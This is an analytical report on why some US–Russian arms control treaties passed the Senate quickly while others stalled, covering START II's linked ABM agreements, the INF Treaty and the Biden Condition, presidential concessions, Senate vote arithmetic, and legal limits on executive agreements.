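The ABM Treaty did not restrict "theater" defenses, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles, but it did not define the line between these and the defenses it restricted. The Clinton administration wanted to be sure that its new theater systems were legal, while Russia worried that they could shoot down its long-range missiles. Under the demarcation statements, interceptors slower than 3 kilometers per second were legal as long as neither side tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometers per second or farther than 3,500 kilometers. The same testing limits applied to faster interceptors, but each country would decide for itself whether those interceptors complied with the treaty.

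The administration had planned to conclude these ABM agreements without the Senate, arguing that replacing the Soviet Union with its successors did not change the treaty's substance. Spring (1997) disagreed in *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run on the ABM*. He pointed out that the memorandum turned a treaty between two countries into one among five, and that only one of the four successors could have a missile defense site. He also cited a 1994 law under which an agreement that substantively modified the ABM Treaty could bind the United States only if the President made it as a treaty.

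The administration did have a precedent, because the Senate had not asked to review the arrangements for the Soviet Union's successors under the INF Treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. But the administration needed the Senate's approval for other treaties. Bunn and Rhinelander say that it promised a Senate vote on the demarcation statements as one of its concessions to get a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention. In May 1997 the Senate unanimously approved an update to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, on condition that Clinton also submit the succession memorandum. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, objected that the condition was "substantively unrelated" to the update, but he accepted it.

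### Each legislature waits for the other

By 2000 the Senate and the Duma had both approved START II, but neither side could bring it into force without further action by the other.

1. Clinton held back all the 1997 agreements until the Duma had approved START II. He planned to send them to the Senate together, hoping that support for START II would carry the less popular ABM agreements.
2. The Duma approved START II with the 2007 deadline. The Senate had approved it with the 2003 deadline, so it had to vote on the protocol before the two countries would have consented to the same treaty.
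3. Article 9 of the Russian ratification law added a further requirement. The translation in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification* says that Russia would exchange instruments only after the United States had ratified the ABM agreements as well as the protocol.
4. Many Republican senators wanted to end the ABM Treaty. They argued that it had lapsed with the Soviet Union and that only Senate approval of the succession memorandum could revive it. They therefore saw rejecting the memorandum as a way to free the United States to build national missile defenses.
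5. Clinton expected to lose and never sent the agreements. A defeat would have blocked START II and also put the ABM Treaty at risk.

Bunn and Rhinelander predicted in 1997 that Senate Republicans would block the ABM agreements. Two days before the Duma's vote, *START II Nears Ratification, Implementation Still at Risk* (Cirincione and Wolfsthal, 2000) called the Senate's rejection of the 1997 agreements "all but certain". *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved* (Bleek, 2000) reported that Clinton had not submitted them largely because Helms had indicated that the ABM agreements would fail.

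Woolf and Goldman think Clinton's plan to send everything together might have worked in 1997 or 1998, when the Senate strongly supported START II. By 2000, intelligence estimates of missile threats from North Korea, Iran and Iraq had strengthened support for missile defense. When the Duma drafted Article 9 in 1998, Russia was worried about American theater defenses, but by 2000 it was much more worried about a national system. The demarcation statements, which dealt only with theater defenses, had become less important to Russia, but its law still required the United States to ratify them.

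Clinton could have sent the Senate only the START II protocol, which was unlikely to be controversial in itself. The Heritage Foundation's *Accept No Russian Conditions to Start II Treaty* argued that the Senate should approve START II without linking it to any other agreement. Such approval would have completed the Senate's part, but Article 9 would still have stopped Russia from exchanging instruments unless its parliament amended the law. Woolf and Goldman think the parliament might have done so if the United States had agreed to stay within the ABM Treaty.

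The other option was a new deal in which Russia would accept a small missile defense site in Alaska and the United States would accept much lower limits in START III. The deal would have required another round of votes in both countries. More than 20 senators vowed to block any deal that allowed only a limited defense, and 34 votes would have been enough to block it.

George W. Bush took no action on the 1997 agreements. On December 13, 2001, he gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002, and the next day Russia declared it was no longer bound by its signature of START II. Three weeks earlier, the two countries had signed the Moscow Treaty, which set lower limits on warheads but did not ban land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

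### How linked conditions lower the odds

When a treaty needs several approvals, its chance of entering into force is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the Senate approves the original text with probability *s*, and the Duma with probability *d*. If nothing else can go wrong, the chance of success is

$$P_1 = s \times d$$

Now suppose the negotiators amend the text to please the Duma. Its chance of approving rises to *d′*, but the Senate has to vote again, and approves the amendment with probability *r*. The chance of success becomes

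$$P_2 = s \times d' \times r$$

The amendment helps only if *P₂* is greater than *P₁*, which means that *r* must be greater than *d*/*d′*. The table shows an example with invented numbers, which are not estimates for START II.

| Illustrative case | Calculation | Chance of entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, one vote in each country | 0.9 × 0.6 | 54% |
| Text amended for the Duma, with an easy second Senate vote | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 65% |
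| The same, but the second vote includes a disputed agreement | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 22% |

In this example, the amendment raises the Duma's chance of approving from 60 to 80 percent. It is therefore worth making only if the Senate has more than a 75 percent chance of approving it (0.6 divided by 0.8). An extension of the deadline alone would probably have met that threshold, but the extension and the ABM agreements together fell far short of it.

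This calculation works even if the steps are not independent, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Delay is dangerous because the probabilities of the later steps can change. For example, the Senate's approval of START II in 1996 was weak evidence of whether it would approve the 1997 agreements in 2000.

Conditions on a treaty's approval differ in how much they reduce the odds of its entry into force. The Senate's resolution said that START II would not bind the United States until the Duma had acted, which only restated the normal rule. Russia's condition on START I was more serious, but Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan could meet it by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, Ukraine wanted security guarantees, compensation and help with disarmament, which other governments could offer. The Duma's condition on START II was much harder to meet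 because it required two-thirds of the US Senate to approve agreements that many senators wanted to defeat.

Legislatures can also express their views without making them conditions of approval. When the Senate approved New START in December 2010, it attached statements about how it interpreted the treaty, and the Duma replied with statements of its own. Neither government considered these legally binding, according to *Strategic Arms Reduction Was Approved* (Chernenko, 2011). Russia's parliament gave its final approval about five weeks after the Senate's vote, and the treaty entered into force ten days later.

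### Who was to blame?

The three years the Senate took to approve START II probably made little difference. For most of that time the treaty could not have entered into force, because START I had not. Helms's dispute over the agencies delayed the vote by several more months, but the Duma then took until 2000 to approve the treaty. A Senate vote in the spring of 1995 might have allowed Yeltsin to press for approval before NATO enlargement became a major issue, but he did not send the treaty to the Duma until that June.

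The Duma caused more of the delay than anyone else, and its delay made a second Senate vote necessary. If the Duma had approved the original treaty in 1996, the two governments could have exchanged instruments without the protocol or the ABM agreements. Its complaints about cost and fairness were reasonable, but it lost much of its leverage by holding out for so long. Washington badly wanted START II in 1996, but by 2001 a new administration cared more about missile defense.

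START II had already been stuck for two years when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Putin had signed the ratification law on May 4, 2000, but neither Clinton nor Bush had sent the Senate the ABM agreements that the law required. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes START II's end to the American withdrawal, and the timing of Russia's announcement supports this. But American plans for missile defense hurt the treaty mostly before the withdrawal, because they gave the Duma a reason to insist on the ABM agreements and Republican senators a reason to reject them.

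The Senate's most damaging decision was to insist, in 1997, on voting on the ABM agreements. If Clinton could have concluded them as executive agreements, only the uncontroversial START II protocol would have needed a two-thirds vote. The Senate had a fair case, since the agreements affected how the United States could defend itself, and Clinton had signed the 1994 law that Spring cited. The two-thirds rule made defeat almost certain, but even a simple majority would have been hard to win because Republicans controlled the Senate.

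Even if the Senate had approved everything in 2000, START II might not have lasted. Article 2 of the Russian law listed an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as grounds for leaving START II, and Putin had told the Duma that Russia would leave if that happened. START II allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice. It could have ended by the end of 2002, five years before the extended deadline for its reductions.

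## Why the INF Treaty and some others passed quickly

Like START II, the INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Treaty ran into a dispute over the ABM Treaty, but it entered into force only 176 days after Reagan and Gorbachev signed it on December 8, 1987. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles.

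### Hearings, inspections and a summit

Reagan sent the treaty to the Senate on January 25, 1988, and the Foreign Relations Committee opened hearings that day. The committee's *The INF Treaty* (1988) covers hearings and drafting sessions on 25 days before the end of March. The Armed Services Committee held its own hearings, and the Intelligence Committee examined how well the United States could check Soviet compliance. Senators sent the administration hundreds of written questions, according to *The Foreign Service Journal* (2012). On March 30 the Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty 17 to 2.

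In early May, just before the floor debate, the two governments discovered they disagreed about inspections. No earlier arms treaty between them had relied so heavily on inspectors. The INF Treaty would station American inspectors at a missile plant near the Ural Mountains and Soviet inspectors at one in Utah, and it would allow each side up to 20 short-notice visits a year to other sites.

The Los Angeles Times' *Shultz, Shevardnadze to Meet on Treaty* listed nine unsettled points. One was whether inspectors could look for single stages of a missile, as the Americans wanted, or only for whole missiles. This mattered because the Soviet plant that had made the banned SS-20 also made the SS-25, a legal long-range missile that looked much like it, and an SS-20 might leave the factory in an SS-25 canister.

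On May 9 Senate leaders postponed the debate until the two governments had settled these points. Secretary of State George Shultz met the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in Geneva on May 11 and 12, and they agreed that Americans could X-ray the larger canisters. One problem remained after the meeting because an American map had mistakenly put an interstate highway inside a missile depot, so Soviet inspections would have closed the road. The Army wanted the boundary moved, and the Soviets asked for a concession in return. The Los Angeles Times' *Announcement From Shultz Was Premature* reports that the United States refused and dropped its request.

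The three committees recommended going ahead on May 16. The postponement had delayed the treaty by about a week and produced clearer inspection rules. The Soviets also had a reason to settle quickly, because Reagan was due in Moscow on May 29 and he and Gorbachev wanted to exchange instruments of ratification there. The two leaders had hoped to sign START I at the same summit, but on May 11, according to the Office of the Historian, Shevardnadze told Shultz that it could not be ready in time. That left the INF Treaty as the main agreement they could complete in Moscow.

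Conservative opponents then tried to amend the treaty. Any change to the text would have needed Soviet agreement, so even one amendment could have caused a long delay. Jesse Helms first argued that Gorbachev's signature was invalid because he led the Communist Party, not the government. The Senate rejected this by 91 to 6, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 565*. Steve Symms of Idaho tried to postpone the treaty until Reagan certified that Moscow was complying with older arms agreements, and got 10 votes on one attempt and 11 on another. Ernest Hollings of South Carolina got the most votes, 28, for a proposal to exempt cruise missiles that carried conventional explosives.

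By May 25, ten attempts to change the text had failed, and Helms told reporters, "I am licked," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. The Senate approved the treaty 93 to 5 on May 27, when Reagan was already in Helsinki on his way to the summit. His chief of staff, Howard Baker, took the documents to Moscow, and the leaders exchanged them on June 1.

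The summit was a deadline only because the people who controlled the Senate's schedule treated it as one. The Democratic majority leader, Robert Byrd of West Virginia, said the date did not bind the Senate, but he cleared the calendar to meet the deadline. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* credited the timely vote mainly to Democrats, who overrode conservative Republicans willing to let the debate run past the summit. In return, the Democrats got a condition that Reagan did not want.

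### The condition on treaty interpretation

In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the ABM Treaty allowed much more than American officials had said since 1972. The treaty banned developing, testing or deploying missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Reagan wanted such defenses for his Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". Under the new interpretation, the ban on development and testing covered only technology that existed in 1972, so the United States could develop and test newer devices such as space-based lasers, but not deploy them.

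The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, based this interpretation on classified records of the negotiations. Most of the senior American negotiators rejected it (Koplow 1989, *Constitutional Bait and Switch*), and so did Nixon, who had signed the treaty. Reagan said he would keep to the original interpretation for the time being as a matter of policy rather than legal obligation.

Sofaer's next argument alarmed senators more. In March 1987 he told them that the Senate consents "to the treaty that was made, irrespective of the explanations" it receives. He later argued that an official explanation bound the President only if the Senate had "generally understood", "clearly intended" and "relied upon" it.

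Those tests would have been very hard to pass. To be safe, senators would have had to write every important explanation into the resolution of ratification, which Koplow thinks could have meant dozens or even hundreds of conditions. Joseph Biden and John Ritch add in *The Treaty Power* that undisputed points would have been the least protected, because senators rarely discuss them at length. Biden sponsored the condition and Ritch worked for the committee, so they were not neutral, but this criticism seems right.

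In February 1988 Shultz assured senators that the administration would keep to the explanations it had given them of the INF Treaty. He would not say that they bound future Presidents. The committee therefore added what became known as the Biden Condition, by 12 votes to 7. In its final form it has four parts:

- The United States must interpret the treaty according to the "common understanding" that the President and the Senate shared when the Senate consented.
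- That understanding rests first on the treaty's text and the resolution of ratification, and then on what the President and authorized officials told the Senate about the text's meaning.
- The United States can adopt a different interpretation only if the Senate consents to a new treaty or protocol, or if Congress passes a law.
- If the President and the Senate had no common understanding of a provision, US law governs its interpretation.

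The condition cites the Constitution as its basis. Its supporters insisted on this because a rule limited to the INF Treaty might have implied that Presidents could reinterpret any treaty that lacked one, including the ABM Treaty. William Cohen, a Republican from Maine, suggested the fourth part, which made the condition easier for other Republicans to accept. The Senate adopted the condition 72 to 27 on May 26. The next day, Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania proposed adding Sofaer's three tests, but his proposal lost 67 to 30.

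Opponents warned that the condition could hold the United States to a stricter version of a treaty than the one that bound Moscow. Biden and Ritch reply that Sofaer never produced a real example, and that a President could renegotiate or withdraw if this happened. After ratifying the INF Treaty, Reagan wrote to the Senate that its resolution could not change the Constitution's division of powers, and that the Supreme Court might have the final say (Reagan Library, 1988).

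Unlike the Duma's condition on START II, this one required nothing from the other country. Reagan gave up some presidential freedom, but the condition hardly delayed the treaty.

### What four other Presidents gave for votes

Kennedy's Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American nuclear tests in the atmosphere but left underground tests legal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, supported it in return for four safeguards: an active program of underground tests, well-maintained weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better detection of foreign tests. Kennedy agreed to all four.

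Nixon won support for the ABM Treaty by promising weapons he already wanted. Before the 1972 summit, the Joint Chiefs and the defense secretary asked for money to modernize American forces, and the administration promised a new submarine, the Trident, and a new bomber, the B-1. Henry Kissinger later said these were things the administration had been "determined to do anyway." Nixon also backed an amendment by Henry Jackson of Washington, a hawkish Democrat, requiring that the next agreement give both sides equal numbers of weapons.

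George W. Bush conceded almost nothing to the Senate to get the Moscow Treaty approved. John Kerry complained that the treaty had no inspection system of its own and relied on START I's, but his attempt to strengthen it failed 50 to 45. Bush had said he would make the cuts with or without a treaty, so senators had little to bargain with. In a floor speech published in Vote Smart's *Moscow Treaty*, Biden said he did not fight for the Senate's powers as he had in 1988 because he thought White House lawyers might advise Bush to drop the treaty and reduce the weapons anyway.

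Obama made the largest concessions to win approval. When he sent New START to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion over ten years to modernize nuclear weapons and their factories, and in November he raised this to about $85 billion. Other Republicans were relying on Jon Kyl's judgment, so officials contacted him at least 30 times, but he withdrew his support that month. Obama kept the offer open and won over Bob Corker, a Republican from Tennessee. He also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defense.

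### The ratification premium

These cases suggest that Democratic Presidents give up more to win Senate approval than Republicans do. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains this "premium" with a game-theory model.

In the model, each politician weighs the cost of weapons against what they gain for the country:

$$U = (1 - m) + g \, \frac{m}{m + f}$$

Here *m* is the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military, *f* is the adversary's share, and *g* measures how hawkish the politician is. The first term is what remains for everything else. The second is the benefit of being stronger relative to the adversary. The politician's preferred level of spending is the value of *m* that makes *U* largest:

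$$m^* = \sqrt{g f} - f$$

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose the adversary spends 0.2 and the United States spends 0.3. A hawk with *g* = 1.25 wants to stay at 0.3, but a dove with *g* = 0.8 would prefer 0.2 even if the adversary cut nothing. If the hawk signs a treaty that cuts weapons, senators can infer that the hawk expects the adversary to comply. They learn much less if the dove signs it, because the dove wanted cuts anyway.

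A dovish President can solve this problem by winning over a hawkish senator who understands the subject, such as Jackson or Kyl. In return, the senator usually gets more military spending in areas that the treaty does not limit. Other senators can trust the endorsement even though they know the President made concessions to get it, because such a senator would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty.

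Kreps and colleagues test this on two pairs of similar agreements, each with one signed by a Republican President and one by a Democrat. The pairs are Nixon's 1972 agreements and Carter's SALT II, and the Moscow Treaty and New START. For SALT II, Carter needed the support of Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat and defense expert. Carter had planned to raise military spending by 3 percent a year after inflation, but Nunn and two colleagues asked for at least 4 to 5 percent. Carter announced about 4 percent in December 1979, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom the study cites, thinks the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in the second half of August. If he is right, bargaining over military spending helped delay the vote until no increase would have been enough to win approval.

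The evidence for the premium is good but limited. Four cases are too few to show how large it usually is, and its cost is hard to measure because Presidents may want some of the spending themselves. Obama, for example, agreed that some modernization was necessary but said the $80 billion was more than he would have preferred. Across arms treaties more broadly, Republican Presidents won larger majorities, but their success rate was not significantly different from that of Democratic Presidents.

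The INF Treaty only partly fits the theory. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) finds that Reagan's reputation as a hawk was crucial to winning support at home, and only four Republicans voted against the treaty. But Reagan still had to make a concession to Democrats who already favored arms control. They wanted protection because they did not trust him to keep to the treaty's agreed meaning.

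The study also explains what presidents give up to win approval better than it explains how long approval takes. Obama gave up far more for New START than Bush did for the Moscow Treaty, but New START was still approved faster.

### Which causes separate fast treaties from slow ones

The table compares the five treaties that entered into force within thirteen months of signing with the seven that took longer or failed. The fast ones are the Limited Test Ban, ABM, INF, Moscow and New START treaties.

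| Possible cause | Fast treaties (5) | Slow or failed treaties (7) |
|---|---|---|
| A Republican President signed it | 3 | 5 |
| Its terms clearly favored the United States | 1 (INF) | 1 (START II) |
| The Joint Chiefs supported it | 5 | At least 2 (SALT II, Comprehensive Test Ban) |
| The President's party controlled the Senate for part of the wait for a vote | 3 | 5 |
| Supporters could point to a deadline | 2 (INF, New START) | 1 (Chemical Weapons Convention) |
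| A dispute over verification threatened approval | 1 (INF) | At least 4 |
| The committee chair held it back against the President's wishes | 0 | 3 |
| The President or another necessary country was not ready to ratify | 0 | 5 |

A President whom hawks trust can win votes more easily, but must also want the treaty. Reagan brought the INF Treaty into force less than six months after signing it, but refused to ratify the Threshold Test Ban Treaty as it stood.

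Terms that favor the United States appeal to senators but can make the other country slow or unwilling to agree. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty, compared with 846 for the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* argues that Gorbachev accepted this because he had concluded that his country could not afford the arms race. START II also favored the United States, and the Duma held it up for years. The article says China still believes it can overtake the United States in AI, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept terms that locked in an American lead.

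Military support was probably necessary for quick approval, since all five fast treaties had it. But it was not sufficient, because SALT II and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty also had it and the Senate approved neither.

Party control matters only when a Democratic President faces a Republican Senate. All three treaties that were before the Senate in that situation were slow or failed. Republican Presidents did much better with Democratic Senates, because most Democrats wanted arms control whoever negotiated it. Those Senates approved the ABM and INF treaties within months and START I in less than a year.

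Deadlines helped bring treaties to a vote when supporters had or nearly had enough votes. For New START, the deadline was January 2011, when a new Senate with more Republicans would take office. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, it was the date the treaty would enter into force.

Verification slowed a treaty only if the two governments could not settle their disputes about it quickly. The INF Treaty had the strictest inspections of its time and the Moscow Treaty added none, but both passed quickly. Shultz and Shevardnadze settled most of their differences over the INF Treaty in two days of talks in May 1988, whereas disagreement over how to measure explosions delayed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty for years.

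The last two rows of the table, the committee chair's attitude and the President's willingness to ratify, best separate the quick treaties from the slow or failed ones. Together they cover every slow or failed treaty except SALT II, which the invasion of Afghanistan ended. This is partly because they describe where treaties got stuck, and twelve cases are too few to prove a cause. They are still useful for judging a future treaty, because both are usually clear early.

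The other government's readiness is harder to predict. Goldfien argues that leaders who do not face competitive elections are freer to make peace with a rival, and that Gorbachev used this freedom. Yeltsin needed the approval of an elected Duma and could not get START II through it. China's leaders are closer to Gorbachev's position, so Chinese ratification would probably depend more on what they wanted than on a legislative vote.

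### Could the Senate elected in 2026 repeat a 71–26 vote?

In December 2010, all 58 Democrats and allied independents voted for New START, along with 13 of the 42 Republicans. The treaty would probably have failed a few weeks later, in the next Senate, where the Democratic side had 53 seats and three of the 13 Republicans had left. With the 10 who remained, it would have had 63 votes, four short of the 67 needed if every senator voted.

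The same arithmetic applies to the Senate elected in November 2026. If all 100 senators vote and the President's party has *N* seats and votes together, the share of the other senators that the President needs is

$$\frac{67 - N}{100 - N}$$

| Seats held by the President's party | Votes needed from the other side | Share of the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 20 of 53 | 38% |
| 50 | 17 of 50 | 34% |
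| 53 | 14 of 47 | 30% |

A few seats more or fewer make little difference, because the President still needs roughly a third of the other party's senators. Obama won 31 percent of the Republicans, which would be barely enough for a President whose party had 53 seats and too little for one whose party had 50.

Being a Republican gives President Trump an advantage in winning Senate approval. In figures compiled by Kreps and colleagues, at least 98 percent of voting Democrats supported each of the ABM, INF, START I and Moscow treaties, all signed by Republican Presidents. If a treaty signed by Trump won 45 Democratic votes, it would need only 22 Republican votes.

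But the most recent of those four votes was in 2003. The model predicts that polarization makes approval harder, partly because the opposing party gains more from denying the President a success. Eleven of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START had left the Senate by early 2021, so past votes are weak evidence of how current senators would treat an arms agreement. A vote like 71–26 is still possible, and a Republican President is more likely to win one, but he would need broad Democratic support and the votes of a large share of his own party.

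## Binding agreements that avoid the two-thirds vote

A President who cannot get 67 votes in the Senate can still bind the United States through an executive agreement, which has the same status as a treaty in international law. One kind, the congressional-executive agreement, must be approved by Congress through an ordinary law. The main example in nuclear arms control is the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972. The other kind, the sole executive agreement, needs no vote, but its subject must fall within the President's own constitutional powers.

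### One summit, two legal forms

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on May 26, 1972, along with the ABM Treaty. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years while the two governments negotiated a fuller treaty. According to Koplow, the United States could keep 1,054 launchers on land and 656 on submarines, and the Soviet Union could keep 1,618 and 740. Both could add some submarine launchers by retiring older ones on land.

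*Presentation of the SALT Agreements to the Congress* (Keeny, 1972), circulated two weeks before the signing, includes a draft paper with two options. In the first, the Senate would approve both agreements by two-thirds, and the House would pass a resolution of support with no legal effect. In the second, only the ABM Treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, and both houses would approve the Interim Agreement by joint resolution, which becomes law when the President signs it. According to the paper, the Senate might object that the second option infringed its treaty power. The proposed answer was that the Interim Agreement could not enter into force before the ABM Treaty, so senators could block both by rejecting the treaty.

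Nixon chose the joint resolution, officially because the agreement was "limited in scope and time" and would be followed by a treaty (State Department, 1972). He was probably not trying to avoid a two-thirds vote, since only two senators opposed either agreement in the end. In *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*, Nixon (1972) called the process a "cooperative venture" with Congress.

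| 1972 | ABM Treaty | Interim Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | May 26 | May 26 |
| Sent to Congress | June 13 | June 13 |
| First House vote | – | Aug. 18 (330–7) |
| Senate vote | Aug. 3 (88–2) | Sept. 14 (88–2) |
| Second House vote | – | Sept. 25 (308–4) |
| In force | Oct. 3 | Oct. 3 |

The executive agreement spent 104 days in Congress, about twice as long as the treaty's 51. Keeny had written in his draft that finishing by August 18 was optimistic, and the final vote came more than five weeks after that date. Joint resolutions can pass faster. In 1947 Congress took about a month to approve the agreement on the United Nations headquarters in New York.

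Senator Henry Jackson caused most of the delay in 1972. He disliked a freeze that left the Soviet Union with 2,358 launchers to America's 1,710, although the United States was ahead in bombers. His amendment asked the President to seek a future treaty that would not limit American long-range forces to levels "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". A dispute over the amendment kept senators from agreeing on a time to vote, according to a 1972 briefing in the Ford Library. They voted 76 to 15 to end debate on September 14, according to the U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions*. Ending debate then required two-thirds of the senators voting, so the resolution still faced a two-thirds vote.

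The Senate adopted Jackson's amendment the same day by 56 to 35, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*. Because the Senate had changed the text, the House had to vote again.

The Jackson amendment did not change the agreement or legally bind the President. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), argues that its purpose was to make Jackson the judge of the next agreement. Its vague wording helped, since Jackson could speak of equal numbers of land-based and sea-based missiles in August and include bombers in September. He later judged that SALT II fell short. The amendment also called for the next agreement to be a treaty, which would again require a two-thirds vote. Carter submitted SALT II as a treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

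The Interim Agreement remained ambiguous even after both houses approved it. It banned new launchers for "heavy" missiles, but the negotiators had not agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Americans put their definition in a separate statement, which the Soviets rejected. Nixon's officials gave Congress the statement, and Henry Kissinger called it a "safeguard". When the Soviets deployed a missile larger than the American definition allowed, some members of Congress complained that the administration had misled them. The US government eventually conceded that the missile did not violate the agreement.

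### When a law is easier to pass than a treaty

Under current rules, a joint resolution needs a majority in the House, which is 218 votes if every member votes. In the Senate, it needs a simple majority to pass but usually 60 votes to end debate. The table shows how many votes would be needed from senators outside the President's party, if that party votes together and all 100 senators vote.

| Senate seats held by the President's party | Others needed for a treaty (67) | Others needed for a law (60) |
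|---|---|---|
| 47 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 17 | 10 |
| 53 | 14 | 7 |

An agreement approved by ordinary legislation needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, seven fewer than a treaty needs when all 100 senators vote. The difference matters more when the President's party holds more seats. If the party holds 53 and all its senators vote in favor, the President needs seven votes from outside the party instead of 14.

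None of the eleven Senate votes on major arms treaties since 1963 had between 60 and 66 senators in favor. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty got 48 votes, and all the others got at least 71. Approving the agreements by law instead would not have changed any of those results, though it might have changed which agreements came to a vote.

SALT II is the treaty that could most plausibly have been approved as an ordinary law instead. In 1979 Democrats held 58 Senate seats and a large majority in the House, so Carter would have needed far fewer Republican votes to pass a law than to win consent to a treaty. But some Democrats had doubts about the agreement, and Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, opposed it.

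Approving an agreement by law takes fewer Senate votes than approving a treaty, but the law must also pass the House, which may be hostile. If the vote on New START had slipped to January 2011, its 63 likely supporters in the new Senate would have been too few to approve a treaty but enough to end debate on a law. But Republicans took over the House that month with 242 of its 435 seats, so Obama would have needed at least 25 Republican votes there and a Speaker willing to schedule the vote. The 1997 ABM agreements would have faced Republican majorities in both houses.

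A law also has to get past more committees than a treaty. Keeny's draft predicted that three or four committees, possibly five, would hold hearings on the SALT agreements, with the same officials testifying at each. A joint resolution that hasn't passed also expires when a Congress ends, unlike a pending treaty, so opponents can defeat it by delay.

Congress can remove some of these obstacles in advance. For trade agreements, it has passed laws that limit debate and forbid amendments, so a simple majority in each house is enough. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate that way in 1993 by 61 to 38, five votes fewer than a treaty would have needed. Arms agreements have no such standing procedure.

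### What a President can do alone

A sole executive agreement can enter into force the day it is signed, as the 1963 agreement to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow did. But that agreement limited no weapons, and it is uncertain whether a President could use a sole executive agreement to limit them.

The Supreme Court has upheld sole executive agreements that settle claims against foreign governments, partly because the President has the power to recognize those governments. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) finds that the courts have said little about how far the President's power to make such agreements extends beyond that. In recent reports to Congress required by the Case-Zablocki Act, the State Department has relied on the President's powers alone for a security agreement and an investment fund with Ukraine,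 and for an agreement on American forces in Ecuador. It usually cites the President's role as commander in chief and the power to conduct foreign relations, though the Constitution expressly grants only the first.

Presidents have relied on their authority as commander in chief to make important agreements, such as the 1898 armistice with Spain. That authority might also cover arms limits, since a President can already choose to keep some weapons out of service. But a binding promise to another country goes further because it also commits later Presidents, whereas a President who acts alone can reverse the decision the next day. Such an agreement can also conflict with Congress's power to raise and fund the armed forces.

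The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements* (1996), a legal opinion for the White House, leaves open how far a President can change treaty obligations alone. It argues in a footnote that even if a President can release the United States from a treaty duty, it does not follow that a President can add to the country's duties. A new limit on weapons would add to those duties.

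Past practice gives little support for a president limiting major arms without the Senate or Congress. The opinion quotes a list of security agreements that took effect without Senate approval, including the Rush-Bagot Agreement of 1817, which limited American and British warships on the Great Lakes. But the Senate approved that agreement the following year at President Monroe's request. According to The ALI Adviser, courts give weight to a long-standing practice if Congress and the executive branch both seem to have accepted it. For major arms limits, the practice has been to seek approval from the Senate or Congress, which makes it harder to defend a president acting alone.

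A President's position is also weakest when Congress has forbidden the action. In arms control, Congress may have done so.

### The statute, phrase by phrase

In 1961 Congress created an arms control agency and, in the same law, restricted how the government could agree to disarm. The restriction is now section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. It bars any action under that chapter of the Code, or under any other Act, that would obligate the country to reduce or limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or "further affirmative legislation" by Congress.

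"Obligate" most naturally means to bind legally, so the ban probably doesn't cover a political commitment or a President's decision to cut weapons without promising anyone.

"Reduce or limit" covers a cap or a freeze as well as a cut, so the Interim Agreement would count even though it did not require the United States to give up any missiles. An agreement to set up a hotline or exchange information would not count.

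The section does not define "armaments". The term clearly includes missiles and warheads, but technology with both civilian and military uses is harder to classify. Another section of the same chapter, on information for arms control officials, lists armaments separately from programs involving "technology with potential military application". This is some evidence that "armaments" has a narrower meaning, though the two sections serve different purposes.

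The 1961 version applied to any agreement to disarm or to reduce or limit forces, however small. Congress narrowed it in 1994 by adding "militarily significant", but set no threshold. An agreement to retire a few obsolete aircraft would probably be allowed, whereas the Interim Agreement's freeze on the main American missile forces would almost certainly not be. The executive branch would make the first judgment about the many possible agreements between those extremes.

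"Further affirmative legislation" means Congress has to pass a new law. A President could not rely on the 1961 law or treat Congress's silence as approval.

The phrase "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act" leaves the most room for argument. An Act is a law passed by Congress, so a President who relied only on constitutional powers could claim not to be acting "pursuant to" one. The 1994 wording makes this claim slightly easier than the 1961 version did, because the earlier version referred to "any other law", which could include the Constitution.

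If the claim were right, a President could escape the ban by citing the Constitution, and the ban would have very little effect. The exception for treaties would also be unnecessary, because the President's power to make treaties comes from the Constitution, not from an Act. Including that exception suggests that Congress meant the ban to cover constitutional powers too. This seems the better reading, but no court has settled the question.

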